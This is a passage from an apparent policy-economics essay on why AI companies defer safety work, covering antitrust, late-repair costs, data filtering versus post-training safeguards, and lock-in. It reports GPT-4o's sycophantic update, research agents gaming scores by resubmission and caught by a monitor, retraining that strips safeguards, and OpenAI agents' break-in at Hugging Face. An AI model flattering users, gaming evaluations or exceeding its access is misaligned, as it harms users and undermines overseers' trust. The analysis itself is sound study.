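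OpenAI proposes measuring that level by perplexity, which reflects how well a pretrained model predicts the next fragment of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own figures on a fixed sample of code. The logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 more recently. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next fragment rose from 37 to 47 percent.

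Pachocki accepted that this tells competitors where OpenAI stands, but such openness can also help firms slow down together, as it did in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes weaknesses in the measure. Companies train on different data and divide text into fragments differently, so their scores may not be comparable. Perplexity may also miss much of what a model gains in post-training.

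*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summarises reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to go further and stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this when he disclosed the delays, but it is unclear how widely staff share these views.

### Why companies can't simply agree to wait

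Even if every AI developer would prefer to slow down together, antitrust law in the United States makes it legally risky for them to sign a contract to do so. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit what competitors supply. If three developers agreed to hold back their next models until March, their customers would have to wait for a better product and could not turn to a rival for it, which is the kind of harm the law exists to prevent. The government and customers could sue, and customers could claim three times their losses.

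If AI companies agreed to slow down, saying that the agreement was for safety might not protect them in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and it was not for the engineers to decide otherwise. The AI companies would be making a very similar argument.

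A company may still legally slow down by itself, publish its safety research, or join its rivals in asking for a law. Courts are also more tolerant of common technical standards than of limits on supply. A promise to wait if the others wait is the approach supported by game theory, but it raises the most legal difficulty because it looks most like an offer to collude. Anthropic made roughly this kind of pledge in June. Tech Trenches objected that the company would never have to keep it, because at least one rival would always refuse.

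Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, while Altman says that companies needn't wait for an antitrust exemption. They are mostly talking about different measures. Altman's examples are independent auditors and written safety cases, in which a company explains before a training run why it expects the run to be safe. A company can adopt either without asking anyone. The cleanest way to get a joint delay, by contrast, would be a law, since companies that obey the same rule have not made an agreement with each other. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next.

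### Doubts about the motives

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, calls this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company shapes the rules to shut out smaller ones. He argues that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that make small custom models cannot. A year earlier, he had made the same charge against Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed, writing that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

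Both could be right, because a sincere proposal can still hurt smaller rivals. Sacks's objection is strongest against rules that apply to every model, and a law limited to frontier models would avoid much of it. His objection also fits Anthropic's requests to Congress better than the delay, which burdens only Anthropic.

Others attribute the delay to Anthropic's stock market listing. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic had listed its shares only 11 days before the November essay, raising $81 billion in the largest such offering on record. People had already suspected that the September essay was marketing for the listing, a reading that Alberto mentions among several in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A company with shares to sell benefits from looking responsible. But marketing is a poor explanation for the delay itself, because Anthropic had disclosed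 it to investors in October as a risk that might slow the company down relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Marketing might explain how Anthropic later presented the delay.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the industry doesn't need to slow down together. He mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. If companies stop on their own when they find a problem, they may not need a common rule. That is plausible for faults that a company notices and would have to pay for, such as a model that breaks out of its test environment, but much less plausible when the damage would fall mostly on strangers.

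Governments have shown little interest in a binding slowdown. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leadership called it a "Cold War playbook". Instead, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but no court can enforce it.

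VandeHei and Allen observed two months later that there were still no new laws and "no real enforcement". Even Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The accord may help companies see what their rivals are doing and so trust one another, but it contains no penalty for carelessness.

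## Whether safety can be added to a model after release

A company has a reason to do safety work before release, even if no law requires it, when the same work would cost much more afterwards. The late-repair multiplier *k* in the decision rule represents this difference in cost. AI companies rarely publish what their repairs cost, so estimates of *k* have to come from ordinary software, experiments on small models and a few well-documented repairs.

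### Late repairs in ordinary software

In 1976 the software engineer Barry Boehm reported that a fault becomes much more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a program. The usual explanation is that later work builds on earlier work. If one sentence in a specification is wrong, programmers may have to change hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of the manual.

Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, wrote that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times" as expensive as doing so during early design. They added "often" to an older version of the claim because the ratio was closer to 5 for small, non-critical systems. Good design also lowered the ratio in large systems by confining most fixes to small, separate parts of the program.

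Estimates for spacecraft and military aircraft are even higher. *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, a NASA study by Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004), estimated that correcting a mistake in the requirements costs 3 to 8 times as much during design as at the start of a project, 21 to 78 times as much during testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 times as much once the system is in operation. The upper figure is plausible for a satellite in orbit, which is hard to reach, but engineers can reach a chatbot on their own company's servers at any time.

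In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) reviewed the evidence and found it weak. Most books and articles that repeat the claim rely on Boehm's work from 1981 or earlier, and nobody can now check many of the original figures. The NASA study lists nine earlier estimates alongside its own. According to Menzies and colleagues, only Boehm's uses real project data, and several of the others are invented examples.

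They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged their working time to the minute. The table gives the median number of minutes developers took to deal with a fault, by when they introduced it and when they removed it.

| Fault introduced | Removed at the earliest check | Removed in integration testing | Removed in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
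| Before development | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 14 | 13 |

The only statistically significant increase was in the time taken to fix planning mistakes, which rose from 8 minutes at the first review to 24 minutes when developers were testing individual pieces of code. Repair times varied so much that the study could have missed a real doubling, but it is very unlikely to have missed a hundredfold increase.

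But the records end before delivery, so they can't be used to measure how much more a repair costs after release. They do contradict Boehm's older charts, which show costs already up 40-fold or more by that point. The projects were also small, with a median of six people working for 61 days, and all of them used the same disciplined method for catching faults early. Menzies and colleagues suggest that modern tools have made most changes cheap, but that a bad early decision about a basic design, such as an aircraft carrier's, may still be too expensive to reverse.

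The filters and written instructions around an AI model are easy to change after release, but pretraining is harder, much like the design of a ship that has already been built.

### Technical debt

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work a shortcut creates later. The shortcut saves time now but makes later changes harder until the team goes back and does the job properly. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued that systems that learn from data build up this debt especially easily. An engineer can often change one part of an ordinary program without affecting the rest. In a trained model, they wrote, "changing anything changes everything", because the model mixes all its inputs together and altering one changes how it uses the others.

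Quick repairs can add to the debt. For example, a team might correct a model's mistakes by training a second model to adjust its answers. The second model learns to correct the first model's particular mistakes, so improving the first model later can make the combined system worse. Other teams may also have started using the model's output without telling anyone, and a repair can break their products.

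Both problems would make *k* grow with time after release. But Sculley and colleagues were describing engineers' experience at Google, and they did not measure how much these problems added to the cost of repairs.

### What post-training leaves behind

In post-training, a developer can reward a model for refusing questions about a dangerous subject. The model can earn those rewards by learning when to refuse, without losing what it learned about the subject in pretraining. Jain and colleagues concluded in 2023 that fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually adds only a thin "wrapper" around what the model can already do. A little more training on a related task can bring the hidden ability back.

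This is why Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Pretraining* that "alignment is *not* unlearning". Other researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge after pretraining, but people with access to the parameters have repeatedly recovered it, usually within a few hundred steps of further training. (Each step adjusts the model slightly in response to a batch of examples.) A business that trains a model on its own harmless documents can also weaken the safeguards by accident.

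In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared late safeguards of this kind with an early one. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion fragments of text. Before training some of the models, they removed documents related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, about 8 percent of the main training data. In one version of the filter, they then used a small model to review the flagged documents from the last part of training and put the harmless ones back.

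The late safeguard was circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal processing when it processes dangerous material. The researchers tested both safeguards with biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Many of these questions come from a public multiple-choice test on which always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, so the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

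The early and late safeguards worked about equally well as long as nobody altered the models. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when a model had to judge each answer separately. Neither noticeably damaged the models' general abilities.

When the researchers tampered with the models by training them further on the missing subject, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the models with only late safeguards withstood. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not weaken the effects of filtering.

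Filtering has a large gap, though. A filtered model could still answer the questions if someone gave it a passage containing the information, or if it could find one with a search engine. Circuit breaking helped with this, so the two safeguards work better together, but no combination withstood an attacker who retrained the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find such a passage could read it themselves, so the model may not help them much. The team also tried to lower the models' scores by teaching them false information about biological threats, but this often raised the scores.

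Even 10,000 steps is not much work for someone who already has the equipment and skill to do 100. O'Brien and colleagues expect collecting good training material to be harder, since the fairly harmless test material they used had cost its creators more than $200,000. Their models were small, had not been trained as chatbots and could not compete with other open models of the same size. It is unknown whether filtering protects a frontier model equally well.

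### Knowledge and behaviour

Maini and colleagues tried to teach good behaviour during pretraining as well as remove bad material. They scored web pages for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite unsafe ones with explanations of the context and the dangers. One example turns the text around a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Other pages became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, or short lessons in ethics. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the full set of measures reduced the share of successful attacks from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. The model did about as well on standard tests but refused somewhat more harmless requests.

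Maini and colleagues tested one safety measure both early and late in training. They inserted a marker into harmful passages during pretraining, so that the model learned to associate the marker with such material. When the model later wrote an answer, the software steered it away from continuations that made the marker likely. They report that the association was brittle when taught only in fine-tuning, and that it failed after further training on harmless data.

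However, O'Brien and colleagues tested versions of these models and found that filtering the pretraining data did not consistently make them harder to retrain for harmful behaviour. Earlier tests had found that models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to trick with certain kinds of request. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because knowledge and behaviour depend on the data in different ways. A precise scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, so a developer can remove those documents to keep the model from learning it. But a model can be rude or go along with a bad request without any rare information, and it may have to see bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. This explanation fits the results so far, but they present it as a hypothesis.

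Adding good examples may therefore be more useful than removing bad ones for changing behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to the pretraining data improved a model's tendencies before any post-training. This benefit added to that of post-training, and the method barely affected the model's general abilities. It also needs no new training algorithm, so companies can more easily fit it into their existing process.

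### The price of going back

The biology experiment gives a rough value for *k*. Reviewing the suspicious documents took 0.83 percent as much computing power as training the model. A company that skipped the filter and later wanted the same protection would have to filter the data and retrain the model, which takes about 121 times the computing power of filtering alone (100.83 divided by 0.83). The ratio would be higher for a larger model trained on the same text, because training would take more computing power and filtering would take the same amount.

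This calculation leaves out the staff time needed to build the filter, and including it would lower the ratio. It also assumes that the company repeats the training run only to add the filter, which few companies would do. A frontier developer is usually already working on another model and can filter the data for that one at the ordinary cost. Until the new model replaces the old one, the company can rely on post-training and filters around the product. This keeps its repair costs low but exposes the public to the weaker safeguards for longer.

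That exposure matters less when a model stays on the company's own servers, because outsiders can't freely retrain it and a thin layer of safety post-training is harder to remove. Some attacks will still get through the company's filters, and if thieves copy the parameters, only the protections inside the model remain.

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model as soon as it is released, and people with bad intentions have good reason to keep using the old copies after a correction. If an open model has a dangerous ability, no amount of spending on a later fix can provide the protection that filtering the training data early would have. O'Brien and colleagues cite 2024 estimates that open models were only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. An ability that one company guards well on its servers may therefore soon be available in a model that nobody can recall.

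Filtering can also be useful for a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could leave sensitive science out of the model and give trusted researchers access to it through a separate database. The provider could then change who has access without retraining the model.

### The case for repairing later

The best argument for releasing first is that nobody knows in advance how people will use a new product. Boehm and Basili wanted faults fixed early, but they made an exception for interactive systems, where users and developers often discover what they need by trying a working version. They warned against treating the resulting changes as avoidable mistakes. OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and learning from how people use them.

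The way people use ChatGPT changed after its release. By spring 2025, many people were asking it for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen much less of a year earlier. No test in 2024 could have measured its effect on people who were not yet using it this way.

In April 2025 OpenAI also showed how fast a company can reverse a change. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong and changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this timeline and is unusually frank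 about the causes.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately did not show what the combination would do, which is much the same problem that Sculley and colleagues had described ten years earlier.

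The repair was quick and probably cheap. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and still had the earlier version, and the new one was only days old, so few users could have grown attached to it. The fault was also obvious in ordinary conversation. If a model slowly made people dependent on it, the problem might take months to attract as much attention, and the version before it might have the same fault.

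But OpenAI could have found this fault before the full release. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company's pre-release checks didn't test for it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because a trial with a small number of users had gone well, a decision it later called wrong. The trial results were misleading because people tend to like flattery, at least at first. A staged release reveals a fault only if the company measures the right thing during the trial.

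The update also reached many people before OpenAI withdrew it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had led one in 100,000 of them to make a harmful decision, 5,000 people would have done so. Nobody has published a count of the people it harmed, and restoring the old version could not undo decisions they had already made.

### Automated repair

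AI may also make later repairs much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy, invented facts and giving in to disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single processor and shared the results.

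Chen and colleagues took several precautions against false success. The agents had to improve the model's results on three to five tests of each fault at once, because a method that improves only one result may not change the model's behaviour more widely. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They also withheld one test for each fault from the agents.

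The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also improved the scores on the hidden tests and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents cost about $4 an hour each in model fees, so running five for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of processors for training. Some agents tried to cheat, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. A monitoring system caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and the researchers excluded those attempts.

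Experienced researchers had also proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after a test, while the agents' best result came from roughly 150 attempts.

A further experiment is closer to what a frontier company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual safety training. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65 percent in a simulated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the model Anthropic released. That result used only about 2,400 training examples, while some published methods have used hundreds of thousands.

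These are impressive results for faults that researchers already know how to measure, but the agents only reduced the faults. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The agents had nothing to work on without a test, so they could not have fixed the problem with OpenAI's April 2025 update before release, when no test for it existed. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They expect faults that appear only over days of independent work to take much longer to study, so safety could improve more slowly than capability.

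If such tools keep getting better, the same repair could cost less next year than today, and *k* would fall below 1, which is a serious economic argument for waiting. But the tools also speed up the work before release. If agents can find a useful safeguard in two days, the company gives up only about two days of early-release gain by letting them finish, plus the gain from any time it spends checking the result.

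### How the cost depends on the fault

The evidence doesn't support a single value of *k* for AI. The values in this table are rough judgements from the cases above, since nobody has measured the cost of the same repair to a frontier model before and after release.

| Fault | What the company can do later | Likely *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour in a hosted model, with a known test | Change the instructions, retrain, or restore an earlier version | Near 1, perhaps lower as tools improve |
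| Dangerous knowledge in a hosted model | Suppress it with post-training and filters | Near 1, but the protection is thinner |
| The same knowledge, if the company wants it gone | Filter the data and repeat pretraining | About 100 or more in computing power |
| Dangerous knowledge in open weights | Publish a safer version | No full repair, because old copies remain |
| A leak of private data, or an attack that has already happened | Prevent the next one | No repair of the original harm |

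A low *k* gives a company more reason to defer safety work. In the earlier example, a company without rivals did the work first, at a cost of 10, because deferring it had an expected cost of 15. If *k* is 1 instead of 5, the expected cost of deferring falls to 7 (a fifth of 10 + 25), so the company defers even without a race. The expected harm to other people is still 100, of which the company pays 5.

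A high *k* deters a company only from faults it will have to repair. OpenAI could close the gaps through which its agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026, but could not undo the break-in. When the damage is permanent, the price of a later repair gives the company little reason to be careful, and its decision depends much more on how much of the harm it has to pay for.

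## How users, customers and revenue make a release hard to reverse

OpenAI was able to undo its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days in April 2025 partly because few people had come to depend on the new version. After a few months, a repair may also drive away some customers. Suppose a fault in a hosted model will cause further harm valued at 500, of which the company would have to pay 25. If the repair costs 10, the company makes it. If the same repair also removes something customers like and loses the company 40 in revenue, the total cost is 50, and the company does better by leaving the fault alone.

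### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they know too little about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

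One of his examples is the car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. People could see the dust and deal with it. Nobody could have predicted the later effects of mass car ownership with enough certainty to justify acting on them, and by the time they were obvious, whole towns depended on driving.

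Collingridge, who did not think better forecasting would solve this problem, advised decision-makers to keep the ability to change a technology even after it has spread. By that standard, keeping a model on the company's own servers is better than releasing its weights openly.

The dilemma is an excuse only for what a company could not have known. A developer that postpones a test it already knows how to run could have had the information while change was still easy. But a developer can't find out everything before release. Anthropic told prospective investors that unexpected capabilities may emerge during training and not become apparent until after deployment, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

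### Why an early lead can last

Economists call an outcome path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events, including minor ones. Paul David used the keyboard as his example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Early typewriter makers arranged the letters so that the metal type bars would jam less often. Better machines removed the problem, but the layout stayed. Typists learned it because most offices had it, so offices kept buying the layout that most typists knew. David thought the layout August Dvorak patented in 1936 was faster, and he cited US Navy experiments in which the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

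W. Brian Arthur modeled the mechanism mathematically in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Increasing returns means a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. In his model, customers arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses whichever product is worth more to them at that moment.

Suppose half the customers prefer product A and half prefer product B. Each customer values their favourite at 10 and the other at 7, plus 1 for each person already using that product. Everyone buys their favourite as long as neither product is more than three users ahead. Once A leads by four, its extra users raise its value to someone who prefers B from 7 to 11, against 10 for B, so every later customer buys A. On average, it takes 16 purchases for one product to get four users ahead, and either is equally likely to do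 so. A few early buyers can therefore determine which product millions of later customers choose.

Now suppose B's developer can add a safeguard worth 2 to every customer, but A may gain some customers in the meantime.

| A's customers when B is released | B's chance of winning without the safeguard | B's chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% |

Waiting for the safeguard is worthwhile only if B loses fewer than two customers to the delay. If the safeguard protects only people who aren't customers, customers don't value it, and any delay reduces B's chances. Catching up later is much harder. When A leads by 100, B has to improve by more than 97 to attract even a customer who prefers B.

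Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the history in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy study badly designed and pointed out that Dvorak had probably been involved in it. In a 1956 government study, typists who switched to his keyboard needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that the Dvorak layout had little or no advantage.

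They also made a more general objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). Lock-in is wasteful only if a better alternative is available and its advantage exceeds the cost of switching. In that case, somebody can profit by arranging the switch, for example by giving the new product away to its first users. They therefore expected harmful lock-in to be rare.

This objection is strong when an inferior product harms its own users, because they will pay to switch, but it is much weaker when the harm is an externality that falls on people who don't use the product. A company that persuades users to leave an unsafe product earns nothing from the other people this protects, so an unsafe product could last even if QWERTY did no harm.

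### GPT-4o's removal and return

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which then had about 700 million weekly users. Many complained, some because they had built their work around the old model and others because they felt they had lost a companion. The next day Altman said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. He later called the sudden removal a mistake and wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology.

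A technical fault also contributed to the complaints. Altman said that the system for choosing between versions of GPT-5 had broken down on launch day, making the new model seem much less capable than it was. Some users would have wanted the old model back because of this even if they had no attachment to it.

But part of what users missed may have been a fault, because the warmth they asked for is hard to separate from GPT-4o's flattery. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o gave sycophantic answers 14.5 percent of the time, compared with 5.2 percent for the main GPT-5 model. OpenAI had not presented the removal of GPT-4o as a safety measure, so it did not abandon a safeguard by bringing it back. A company that did want to withdraw a model for flattering its users, though, would face resistance from the people the flattery affected most.

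OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing the model each day. If that is a share of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week, it comes to about 800,000 people. Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, so the share among them was higher. By then, families had sued OpenAI over the model's conversations with their relatives.

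The company said it had used the complaints to improve the personality of its newer models and give users more control over it. This partly supports Liebowitz and Margolis, since most people moved once they had an alternative they liked. Moving them meant keeping the older model in use for another six months.

### Anthropic's need for the next model

The businesses that provide most of Anthropic's revenue can leave more easily. Drawing on the company's share prospectus, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that many are not tied to long contracts and that five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In the first half of the year, 83 percent of revenue depended on how much customers used its models, according to *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (The Irish Times,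 2026). A customer who prefers a rival's new model can use Claude less.

Anthropic can't cut its costs as easily. By the end of September it had committed about $895 billion, almost all of it for computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) explains that it must pay for much of this capacity whether it uses it or not. Unlike in Arthur's model, where customers get locked in, the customers here can leave fairly easily and the supplier is bound by its commitments.

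Anthropic needs new models to keep its customers. The Indian Express reported that a draft of the company's prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to stay competitive. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of the last quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. It also quotes the company's admission that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors.

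These figures allow a rough estimate of what a delay could cost. Revenue rose 47 percent, from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third. If growth continued at that rate and depended entirely on new models, a six-week delay that pushed all of it back by six weeks would reduce the next quarter's revenue from about $25 billion to about $21 billion.

However, growth had slowed by then. According to The Irish Times, former internet analyst Henry Blodget calculated that revenue grew by 88 percent in February but only 4 percent in September. At 4 percent a month, the same delay would cost about $1 billion. The true loss could be smaller, since existing products still sell and pretraining affects revenue only months later. It could also be larger if customers left for good. The early-release gain *b* is greatest when a company is growing fastest, which is also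 when its product reaches the most new users.

Anthropic could afford either loss, since it had $132 billion in cash and investments at the end of June, but a long halt would be harder to afford. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending on computing. Each new spending commitment therefore shortens the halt the company could afford, and the company makes these commitments years before it knows what faults its future models will have.

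Even enforcing existing rules reduces a developer's revenue. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic estimates 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its policies or commercial terms. The company continues to earn money from such customers while it investigates them. It expects their share of revenue to fall as enforcement improves, but faster enforcement would reduce its revenue immediately.

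Anthropic also depends on its current models to develop later ones. If it withdrew a faulty model completely, it would lose sales and slow down its own research, possibly including research on repairing the fault. OpenAI accepted some slowdown of this kind when it stopped internal use of its most capable models for 11 days in September. Anthropic's prospectus warns that using AI for research may make capabilities advance faster than safety work, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that models could also pass flaws on to their successors, where the flaws would be hard to detect or repair.

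The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. The company's own wording may be more cautious. Prospectuses also list risks that the company may not expect to happen, so the revenue and spending figures are better evidence of the pressure to keep releasing models.

### Social media and the Boeing 737 MAX

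Social media companies added many protections for children only after most teenagers had joined. The US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* reported that up to 95 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 used a social media platform. Instagram, which launched in 2010, began making new accounts for under-16s private by default in 2021 and extended this to existing accounts in 2024.

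Court records suggest that the prospect of losing users was one reason for the delay. In a brief unsealed in California in November 2025, school districts and others suing Instagram's owner, Meta, quote internal documents about a 2019 proposal to make teenagers' accounts private. According to the brief, Meta's growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million active teenage users a year if it made the change. Meta says the plaintiffs quote its documents selectively, and no court had tested these claims when the brief became public. If the estimate is genuine, it measures a loss that would have been hard to measure in 2010, when Instagram had no teenage users.

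Social media and chatbots differ most in why people stay. A teenager who quits Instagram on their own loses contact with friends who remain, as in Arthur's model. Someone who leaves a chatbot may lose saved conversations and a familiar personality, but the new chatbot works just as well even if none of their friends use it. Chatbot companies have also reacted sooner. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, though only after parents had sued.

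Australia has shown that platforms can act quickly when the law requires it. Since 10 December 2025, the main platforms have had to keep under-16s from holding accounts. By mid-January they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the government's eSafety Commissioner. Because the law covered whole groups of friends at once, each child lost less by leaving. This figure doesn't measure how many children stayed away, since some will have opened new accounts.

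The Boeing 737 MAX better illustrates how competition can affect a design. Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in December 2010, and by the following summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, was ordering hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Boeing put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new aircraft. In its final report in September 2020, a US House committee found that Boeing was under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the new Airbus.

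Existing 737 users shaped the 737 MAX much as trained typists had shaped the keyboard. Airlines employed thousands of 737 pilots and wanted to avoid expensive retraining. According to the House report, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per MAX if pilots needed simulator training to fly it.

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS. As a result, pilot manuals and training materials for US airlines did not mention MCAS.

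In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, the automated flight-control software on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. That December, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. Regulators then grounded the fleet, and the US grounding lasted 20 months. By January 2020, Boeing put its own costs at more than $18 billion.

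The repair was fairly modest. MCAS now compares two sensors and pushes the nose down only once per event, and pilots train for it in a simulator. Most of Boeing's costs came from halted deliveries, disrupted production and compensation to airlines. A company that estimates *k* by counting only its engineers' time will greatly underestimate the cost of a late repair.

An AI company can update a hosted model without taking it out of service, so a fix would normally cost far less than grounding a fleet of aircraft. But aviation has accident investigators, flight recorders and regulators who can stop a fleet from flying. When a chatbot gives harmful advice in private, there may be no wreckage to investigate, and nobody may connect similar cases.

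### Late corrections that worked

Late correction has sometimes worked well. The first US federal safety standards for cars took effect in 1967 and 1968, decades after mass production began. They applied to new cars, so owners did not have to rebuild old ones. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated in 2015 that safety technologies, some of them older than the standards, had saved more than 600,000 lives since 1960.

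Safety improvements in new cars spread slowly because cars last for many years, but AI models are replaced much faster. If most of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent models, a safeguard in the next one could reach most paid use within months. Fast turnover helps only if the company is willing to add the safeguard and the old fault hasn't carried over to the new model. It helps much less with open-weight models.

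The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals is a harder test, because the harm fell on the whole world. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers were already using CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol.

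Countries have since phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty originally covered, according to the United Nations. A 1997 study for Canada's environment department estimated that the treaty would cost $235 billion worldwide through 2060. It estimated the benefits to fishing, farming and materials at $459 billion, without counting more than 300,000 avoided deaths from skin cancer.

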